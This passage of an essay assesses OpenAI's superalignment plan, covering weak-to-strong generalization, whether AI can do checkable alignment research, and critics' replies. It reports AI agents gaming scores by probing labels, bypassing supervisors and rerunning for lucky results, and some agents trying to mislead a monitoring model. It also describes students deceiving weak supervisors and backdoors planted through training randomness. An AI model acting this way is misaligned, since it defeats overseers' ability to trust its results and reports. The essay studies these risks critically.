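If the stronger model already has the relevant knowledge, the supervisor may matter surprisingly little. In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025), researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere trained models on labels the models had generated themselves, with no outside supervisor. On three tasks, including checking mathematical answers and judging truthfulness, this worked as well as training on correct labels. The result is strong evidence that training can draw out knowledge a model already has. But EleutherAI had pointed out that a model retrained repeatedly on its own labels might settle on whatever concept is most prominent in it, even if people meant a different one. For example, "true" and "what a well-informed person would say" give the same answer to most questions that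 people can check, but different answers to the questions for which people would need the method.

*Trust Functions* (2026) reports that strong models trained on weak labels generally still perform worse than those trained on correct labels, and proposes learning which weak labels to trust. Burns and colleagues had tried a crude version of this, keeping only the labels the supervisor was most confident about, and found that it helped only when the labels were very poor.

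### Ability and intention

All these experiments measure whether a student gives correct answers, but none gives the student a reason to hide what it knows. Burns and colleagues said that their plan assumes pretrained models have no long-term goals and do not deceive. If that is wrong, a model could answer well wherever it expects people to check and badly elsewhere. In a post on the forum LessWrong, Ansh wrote that it was unclear how anyone could become confident that the method works on models that scheme against their overseers, but did not think this fatal.

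In *Super(ficial)-alignment*, Yang, Shen and colleagues (2024) tested whether student models mislead their supervisors. A weak model trained each student to be harmless, while a second training signal conflicted with that goal, for instance by rewarding harmful predictions. The conflict made students fail on examples they would otherwise have got right. They measured what share of these failures occurred on examples where a large model with correct training was confident and the small model was not. In their reward-modelling tests, the share was around a fifth or more, and above half in some pairings. It grew as the gap between the models widened, and using intermediate models reduced it somewhat.

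Yang and colleagues call this deception, but the evidence doesn't support so strong a word. A student under two conflicting pressures will tend to fail where its supervisor's signal is weakest, even if it has no intention to hide anything. That might also explain why training only on the supervisor's correct and confident labels didn't help, since this removes supervision from the areas where the failures occur. The result is bad for a human supervisor whether or not the student intends to deceive, because the errors collect where people are least able to notice them.

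In *Evaluating Risks in Weak-to-Strong Alignment*, Osooli, Batool and colleagues (2026) also found students that were confidently wrong where the supervisor was unsure. These errors were most common when the student's scores varied widely, and the researchers suggest using this variation as an early warning. They also derived an upper limit on the student's error that rises as the student disagrees more with the supervisor. Disagreement can therefore mean that the student has corrected a mistake or made a new one, and a person without the right answer cannot tell which.

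### Leike's warning about "flying blind"

A year before the paper, Leike argued in *Why I’m optimistic about our alignment approach* that developers should try hard to avoid relying on generalization. Once they rely on it instead of evaluating what their systems do, he wrote, they are "flying blind", because they can't know whether it still works. He accepted generalization as a way to save labour, as when a reward model extends human judgments to more examples of the same kind. For difficult tasks, he wanted people to be able to trace every judgment back to something they had evaluated, with AI assistance if necessary.

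The paper he then co-wrote does not answer this warning, because it shows that generalization often works better than one might expect on tasks with an answer key, and the warning concerns tasks without one. Burns and colleagues listed as an open question whether anyone can reliably estimate a model's errors without labels.

Leike soon returned to the problem in *Combining weak-to-strong generalization with scalable oversight*. He wrote that using the method on tasks nobody can evaluate requires a "leap of faith", and that he was "not a fan". He expected superhuman models to understand when people were taking that leap, and thought this would be a natural moment for a model to turn on them.

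He preferred to combine the method with scalable oversight. Developers could, for example, train their main model with AI-assisted human feedback, then use weak-to-strong training to produce a separate reward model and see whether it gives high scores to the main model's behaviour. This fits his earlier position because generalization adds a check without replacing any existing ones. The check would be weaker if both models had learned the same human errors.

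Ansh suggested relying on a different kind of generalization. Developers could train AI on hard subjects where people can evaluate the work well, perhaps including designing secure cryptography, and hope that the good behaviour carries over to alignment research. People would then have trustworthy labels for difficult work, but a scheming model could still behave well only in the subjects it knows people can check.

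Leike wanted these techniques to work only on models with up to about 10,000 times the effective pretraining compute of a human-level model, and put superintelligence at more than ten billion times. His rough guess was that simple weak-to-strong training might cover a factor of ten, the advantage of evaluating over generating another factor of 10 to 100, and scalable oversight or other techniques the rest. On this plan, a weak supervisor only has to train an automated researcher well enough for people to use its work, and that researcher has to find a method for training models beyond that range, up to superintelligence.

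## Can AI do alignment research that people can check?

The plan depends on the work of an automated researcher produced through weak supervision, so people need to be able to tell whether that work is good.

Leike's goal is modest enough that an imperfect system could meet it. As he explained in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach*, the system only has to make more progress on alignment than people can. It could fail to mention some flaws in a proposal, as long as people had another way to find them. People would have to mistrust its work anyway and discard whatever they couldn't rigorously evaluate.

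In *OpenAI Launches Superalignment Taskforce*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2023) compared this to a game of telephone. He expected flaws to accumulate if people aligned one system, which aligned a second, which aligned a third. Leike replied in the comments that the first system only has to suggest a better technique. People would then use the technique themselves to train the next model, so the chain would never be longer than one link. This works as long as people can judge the technique.

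OpenAI planned a pipeline with three parts for aligning the first automated researcher:

1. A scalable training method. AI systems help people evaluate difficult work, and researchers study how this supervision generalizes to tasks that people can't supervise.
2. Validation. Automated tools search the trained model for bad behaviour and for signs of trouble in its internal workings.
3. A stress test. Developers deliberately train misaligned models and check that the pipeline catches the worst kinds of misalignment.

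Mowshowitz objected that the danger comes from faults developers haven't thought of and so can't plant. He also thought that fixing whatever the tools detect would select for models with faults the tools miss. Leike answered that this depends on how often developers consult the tools. If they submit one model a week for a yes-or-no verdict, they learn at most one bit a week about how to pass. That limits accidental overfitting, but it doesn't help with faults the tools could never detect.

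### Is research easier to judge than to do?

Leike's clearest example of work that is easier to check than to do comes from computer science. A computer can quickly check a proposed solution to any problem in the class called NP. Most computer scientists believe that P ≠ NP, which means that for many of these problems no method can find a solution quickly. Mowshowitz pointed out that this applies to precisely specified problems, where a solution either works or doesn't, whereas much alignment research is less clear-cut.

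Leike also cited an experiment in which critiques written by a language model helped people find 50% more flaws than they found alone. The model wasn't superhuman and the task wasn't hard, so he found the result surprisingly strong, but he wondered whether the people had not been very careful. The same research compared the flaws a model could recognise with those it would point out when asked. The gap was small, which is encouraging, but it did not shrink as models grew.

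Leike's evidence about research itself came from NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference. In 2021 its organisers gave 882 submissions to two independent committees, which agreed on whether to accept or reject 77% of them. Leike called this "an incredibly high agreement rate", and estimated that a paper takes more than 1,000 hours to write and about 12 hours to review.

It looks less impressive next to chance. Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2021), in *The NeurIPS 2021 Consistency Experiment*, report that the committees accepted 22.7% of the papers on average. Two committees accepting that share at random would agree whenever both accepted or both rejected a paper:

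0.227² + 0.773² ≈ 0.65

So chance alone gives about 65% agreement, and the real committees covered about a third of the distance from there to perfect agreement. (In a smaller experiment in 2014 the acceptance rate was 25%, which gives a chance level of 62.5%. The committees agreed on 74%.)

Leike's other figure, 94% agreement on the papers chosen for talks and spotlights, is almost entirely due to chance. The committees picked 29 and 25 papers, and only three were on both lists. Agreement was high because both committees passed over nearly all the other papers.

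Leike had asked whether agreement no better than chance would count against his view. The committees did beat chance on acceptance, so a few hours of review give some information about quality. Many of the disagreements concerned borderline papers. But sometimes one committee found an incorrect proof or a flawed method that the other had missed, and a single missed error like that could be disastrous in research on aligning a powerful system. Mowshowitz added that most of the 1,000 hours go into work that takes little insight. He likened the comparison to setting the hours needed to paint a house against the seconds needed to judge the colour.

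Leike himself gave examples of work that is harder to check than to produce. It is easier to write your signature than to verify it, and easier to encrypt a picture of a dog than to tell whether encrypted data contains one. Work designed to deceive may also be much harder to evaluate than honest work. For example, someone who controls only the random numbers used in training can plant a backdoor in a model, a hidden weakness that they can exploit later. A reviewer who had never heard of this trick would approve the code.

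Critics of automated alignment research argue that when people select the research that convinces them, they also select research that fools them. Suppose an AI system produces a million proposals, of which 100 would work, and reviewers accept all 100 and correctly reject 99.9% of the rest. They would still accept about 1,000 bad proposals, so about ten of every eleven they accept would be bad. Training the system on their approval could make this worse, because the system would learn what they find convincing.

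Leike accepted that optimising any measure too hard will eventually produce research that looks compelling but is fundamentally flawed, though he expected some measures to stay useful for a while. He also argued that if alignment research is no easier to evaluate than to produce, human researchers face the same problem, since anyone who found a solution could not convince the others. The critics have a good answer, which is that a system trained on approval, unlike a human researcher making honest mistakes, makes the mistakes that reviewers tend to miss.

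This matters more in some fields than in others. A proof checker can reject a bad proof however persuasive it looks. In philosophy, people can argue over a bad argument for centuries. Alignment research is somewhere in between. Leike's rule of discarding unverified work helps in the clear cases, but only if people notice that evidence is missing. For example, if a model's code relies on a number being prime and the model can't show that it is, people can discard the code, though they will sometimes lose code that works.

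### Can a useful researcher be weak enough to be safe?

Leike thought an automated researcher could be narrower than a general assistant. It wouldn't need to know much about biology, physics or human society, and developers could deliberately damage its knowledge of these subjects. It also wouldn't need to run arbitrary code or deal with large numbers of people. Since the company wouldn't be selling it, developers could accept safeguards that made it slower or more expensive. He didn't expect these measures to contain a very smart system that tried to escape. He also noted that alignment research needs unusually close scrutiny, because a system that influences how its successors are built could use that influence to gain power.

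Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and others who share its views doubt that such a system would be useful. They think good alignment research requires creative planning towards goals, the same ability that would make an AI system dangerous. They argue that a system without this ability would fail to foresee how more powerful ones might seek power. Leike replied that much weaker systems could clearly help with his team's kind of research, and that the team could demonstrate this.

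Mowshowitz argued that a human-level alignment researcher would have to be an AGI, because alignment research takes such a wide range of skills. The plan's first step would then be to build the kind of system that people don't yet know how to make safe. He agreed that Leike's example of a theorem prover would be safe and useful, but he didn't think it could replace human researchers.

Connor Leahy, chief executive of the AI company Conjecture, also argued that developers must solve alignment before they build human-level AI. Leike answered that alignment is a matter of degree, and that a roughly human-level system is much easier to align than a superintelligence. Leahy called this a sensible point, but asked how OpenAI would make sure the system was human-level "and no more".

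Leike replied to this worry that models had been moving fairly slowly through the range of human ability. They were far better than people at some tasks and far worse at others, so he expected a period in which they would be very useful for alignment research. *Could We Automate AI Alignment Research?* points out that this plan depends on the automated researcher being easier to align than AGI in general. If it needs nearly all the abilities of an AGI, aligning it isn't a much more modest goal than aligning AGI.

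### Would alignment gain as much as capabilities?

Leike's team spent most of its time on ordinary machine learning work, which meant looking at data, writing code, training models and studying plots. An AI system that can do this work can also help make AI more capable, and companies have strong reasons to use it that way.

Leike first answered that machine learning researchers would automate their work anyway, as soon as they could. Mowshowitz called this an argument for deep pessimism. Leike explained that his team was only trying to have alignment techniques ready for when AI could do research, not to teach it how. This is a fair defence of the team, but it doesn't show that alignment would keep up.

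He also argued that automation would let companies turn computing power directly into alignment research. If alignment fell behind, a safety team could ask for more chips, which is easier than asking colleagues to stop work they are excited about. However, OpenAI reportedly refused the Superalignment team's requests for chips, which is evidence against his argument. Mowshowitz also saw a problem with the incentives, because a company that builds AGI first gets much of the benefit but bears only a small fraction of the harm if the system kills everyone.

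Leike suggested focusing on tasks that help alignment more than capabilities, such as choosing better research projects. But choosing projects was also the task he would least like to entrust to a model whose alignment was in doubt. He also noted that growth in computing power had driven past progress in AI more than research had, which would limit how much an automated researcher could speed up capabilities. He didn't put much weight on this argument, since the trend might not last.

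### The April 2026 experiment

Wen and colleagues at Anthropic have since tested how well AI can do this work. They chose weak-to-strong training as the problem because results can be scored clearly using PGR. Two of the researchers first worked on it by hand for seven days and reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 then reached 0.97 in five days, at a cost of about $18,000.

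Each agent worked in its own sandbox, an isolated computing environment, where it proposed ideas, ran experiments and submitted predictions to a server that returned a PGR. The agents shared findings on a forum. They did best when each began from a different, vaguely described direction. Without these directions, they soon settled on similar ideas, though Anthropic reports that they still scored almost three times the human result.

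The agents also gamed the score in ways that none of the researchers had predicted:

- On mathematics problems, one agent noticed that the most common answer was usually right and ignored the weak supervisor.
- On coding problems, agents ran the code to see whether it worked, which bypassed both the supervisor and the student.
- Some retrained with many random starting points and kept the luckiest result.
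- Some changed one prediction at a time and watched the score to discover the correct label.

When the researchers blocked some of these tricks, the agents found others. Anthropic says it detected and disqualified entries that used such tricks. But the agents could submit as often as they liked, so even the legitimate entries were partly fitted to the test. The 0.97 therefore probably overestimates how well the method would do elsewhere.

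Results on new data are more informative. The best method recovered 0.94 of the gap in mathematics and 0.47 in coding, which was still about double the human baseline. The second method recovered 0.75 in mathematics but made coding performance worse. Wen and colleagues then tried one of the leading methods on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training system. The model's score rose by half a point, which was within the noise. They suspected the gain was small because they had tried only a simple version of the method.

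The experiment gives some support to Leike's claim about evaluation. The researchers could still understand the agents' ideas, and checking them took far less time than coming up with them would have. The researchers expect this to get harder if developers reward agents only for results.

### The August 2026 follow-up

Four months later, Chen, Wen and Kirchner gave agents a task closer to everyday safety work (*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*). They chose ten failures, including deception, sycophancy and privacy violations, and a small open model that showed each one. Five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each failure for up to 48 hours. The agents had about 30 minutes of training on one chip for each method they proposed.

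A method's score was the share of the gap it closed between the untrained model and a perfect result, combined across three to five benchmarks. A method that failed to improve any one of them scored zero. The agents couldn't copy answers from a stronger model, and a separate Claude model checked their code for violations before it ran.

The share of the gap closed by the best methods ranged from 26% for sycophancy to 96% for reward hacking, where a model exploits flaws in a score instead of doing the task. For all ten failures, the top method also improved results on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times the size of the originals.

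As a side effect, scores for following instructions fell in all ten cases, by about 10 to 12 points in five of them. Chen and colleagues had a rule against methods that damaged general abilities, but with only 200 test questions they could detect only large drops.

They also asked 28 experienced safety researchers for ideas on seven of the failures, allowing up to eight hours for each idea. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven. The comparison favours the agents, though, because they could test and revise about 150 methods per failure, while the researchers could not revise their ideas. Chen and colleagues therefore don't treat it as a direct contest. Starting agents from a human idea made no difference to how well they did, which may be the more useful result.

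A monitor found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In most of these, an agent resubmitted an unchanged model hoping for a luckier score, but in eight, an agent tried to mislead the reviewing model about a forbidden plan. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that the monitor caught most of the cheating, since Opus 4.8 still tends to reveal such plans in its visible reasoning, but warns that later models may not.

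These agents were general-purpose models that searched the web, wrote and ran code, and kept notes between sessions, unlike the narrow system Leike had described in 2022. Internet access may have been unnecessary, since removing it in one trial did no measurable harm. But the important precautions were hidden test data and close monitoring, and neither depends on the AI researcher being weak.

One part of the study came close to testing the central idea of OpenAI's plan. Claude Sonnet 5 had 60 hours to improve an early version of Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. This early version had not yet had most of Anthropic's alignment training. Using about 2,400 training examples, Sonnet 5 closed 65% of the safety gap, compared with 72% for the released model. This is impressive, but Sonnet 5 optimised against the same kind of automated audit that measured its success. The two models were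 also close in ability, and the early version had already had some alignment training.

### Research without a score

Both experiments gave the agents a number to improve. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), by researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, considers tasks that have no such number. The researchers focus on "hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks", which lack clear criteria for success and which people judge in systematically flawed ways. They argue that automated research could lead people to believe a dangerous model is safe, even if no AI system is trying to sabotage the research.

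One such task is inferring from a test result how a model will behave after release. Another is combining many results into an overall judgement of safety. Suppose ten studies each have a 10% chance of being wrong. The chance that all ten are wrong is one in ten billion if their errors are independent, but one in ten if they all rely on the same assumption and the 10% is the chance that this assumption is false. An overall judgement that wrongly treats the errors as independent can therefore be far too confident, even if every study was careful.

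People make these mistakes too, but Bowkis and colleagues expect them to be harder to catch when AI makes them. Training AI on human approval leaves in the errors that reviewers overlook. AI systems also make mistakes that people wouldn't think to look for, such as choosing a file name that reveals to a model that it is being tested. And they can produce far more research than people have time to review.

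Other fields often correct their errors when later experiments fail, but in alignment the failed experiment might be the release of a dangerous model. Bowkis and colleagues also doubt that existing scalable oversight methods would solve the problem. These methods break a hard judgement into easier ones, but don't properly account for shared uncertainty when combining the answers. Bowkis and colleagues suggest testing AI researchers on completed projects whose results are too recent to be in the training data, and planting errors in a collection of papers to see which errors reviewers miss.

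Chen and colleagues respond that their own setting is comparatively safe because a benchmark tests whether a fix works. This is true of individual fixes, but somebody still has to decide which failures need a benchmark and whether a model that passes every benchmark is safe to release.

Leike had acknowledged much of this problem in January 2026, in *Alignment is not solved*. His team had spent a good part of 2025 on hard fuzzy tasks without much progress, and didn't really know why. He still thought the automated researcher was "in sight". Claude was writing almost all of the team's research code and reading most of the transcripts of model behaviour, and it had passed the team's brainstorming interview for researchers.

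He argued that researchers could already measure progress in many areas of alignment, and that decisions requiring good research judgement took up only a small part of their time. Where models lacked that judgement, they could try many ideas, keep the promising ones and replicate the most interesting results many times.

A reader commented on the post that science corrects itself because different groups make different mistakes, whereas copies of one model tend to make the same ones. The reader also doubted that people could check the fuzzy decisions separately, since even routine coding involves choices about what to plot and which patterns deserve attention. Replication by the same model would expose a lucky run, but a mistake about what an experiment measures would probably recur in every copy.
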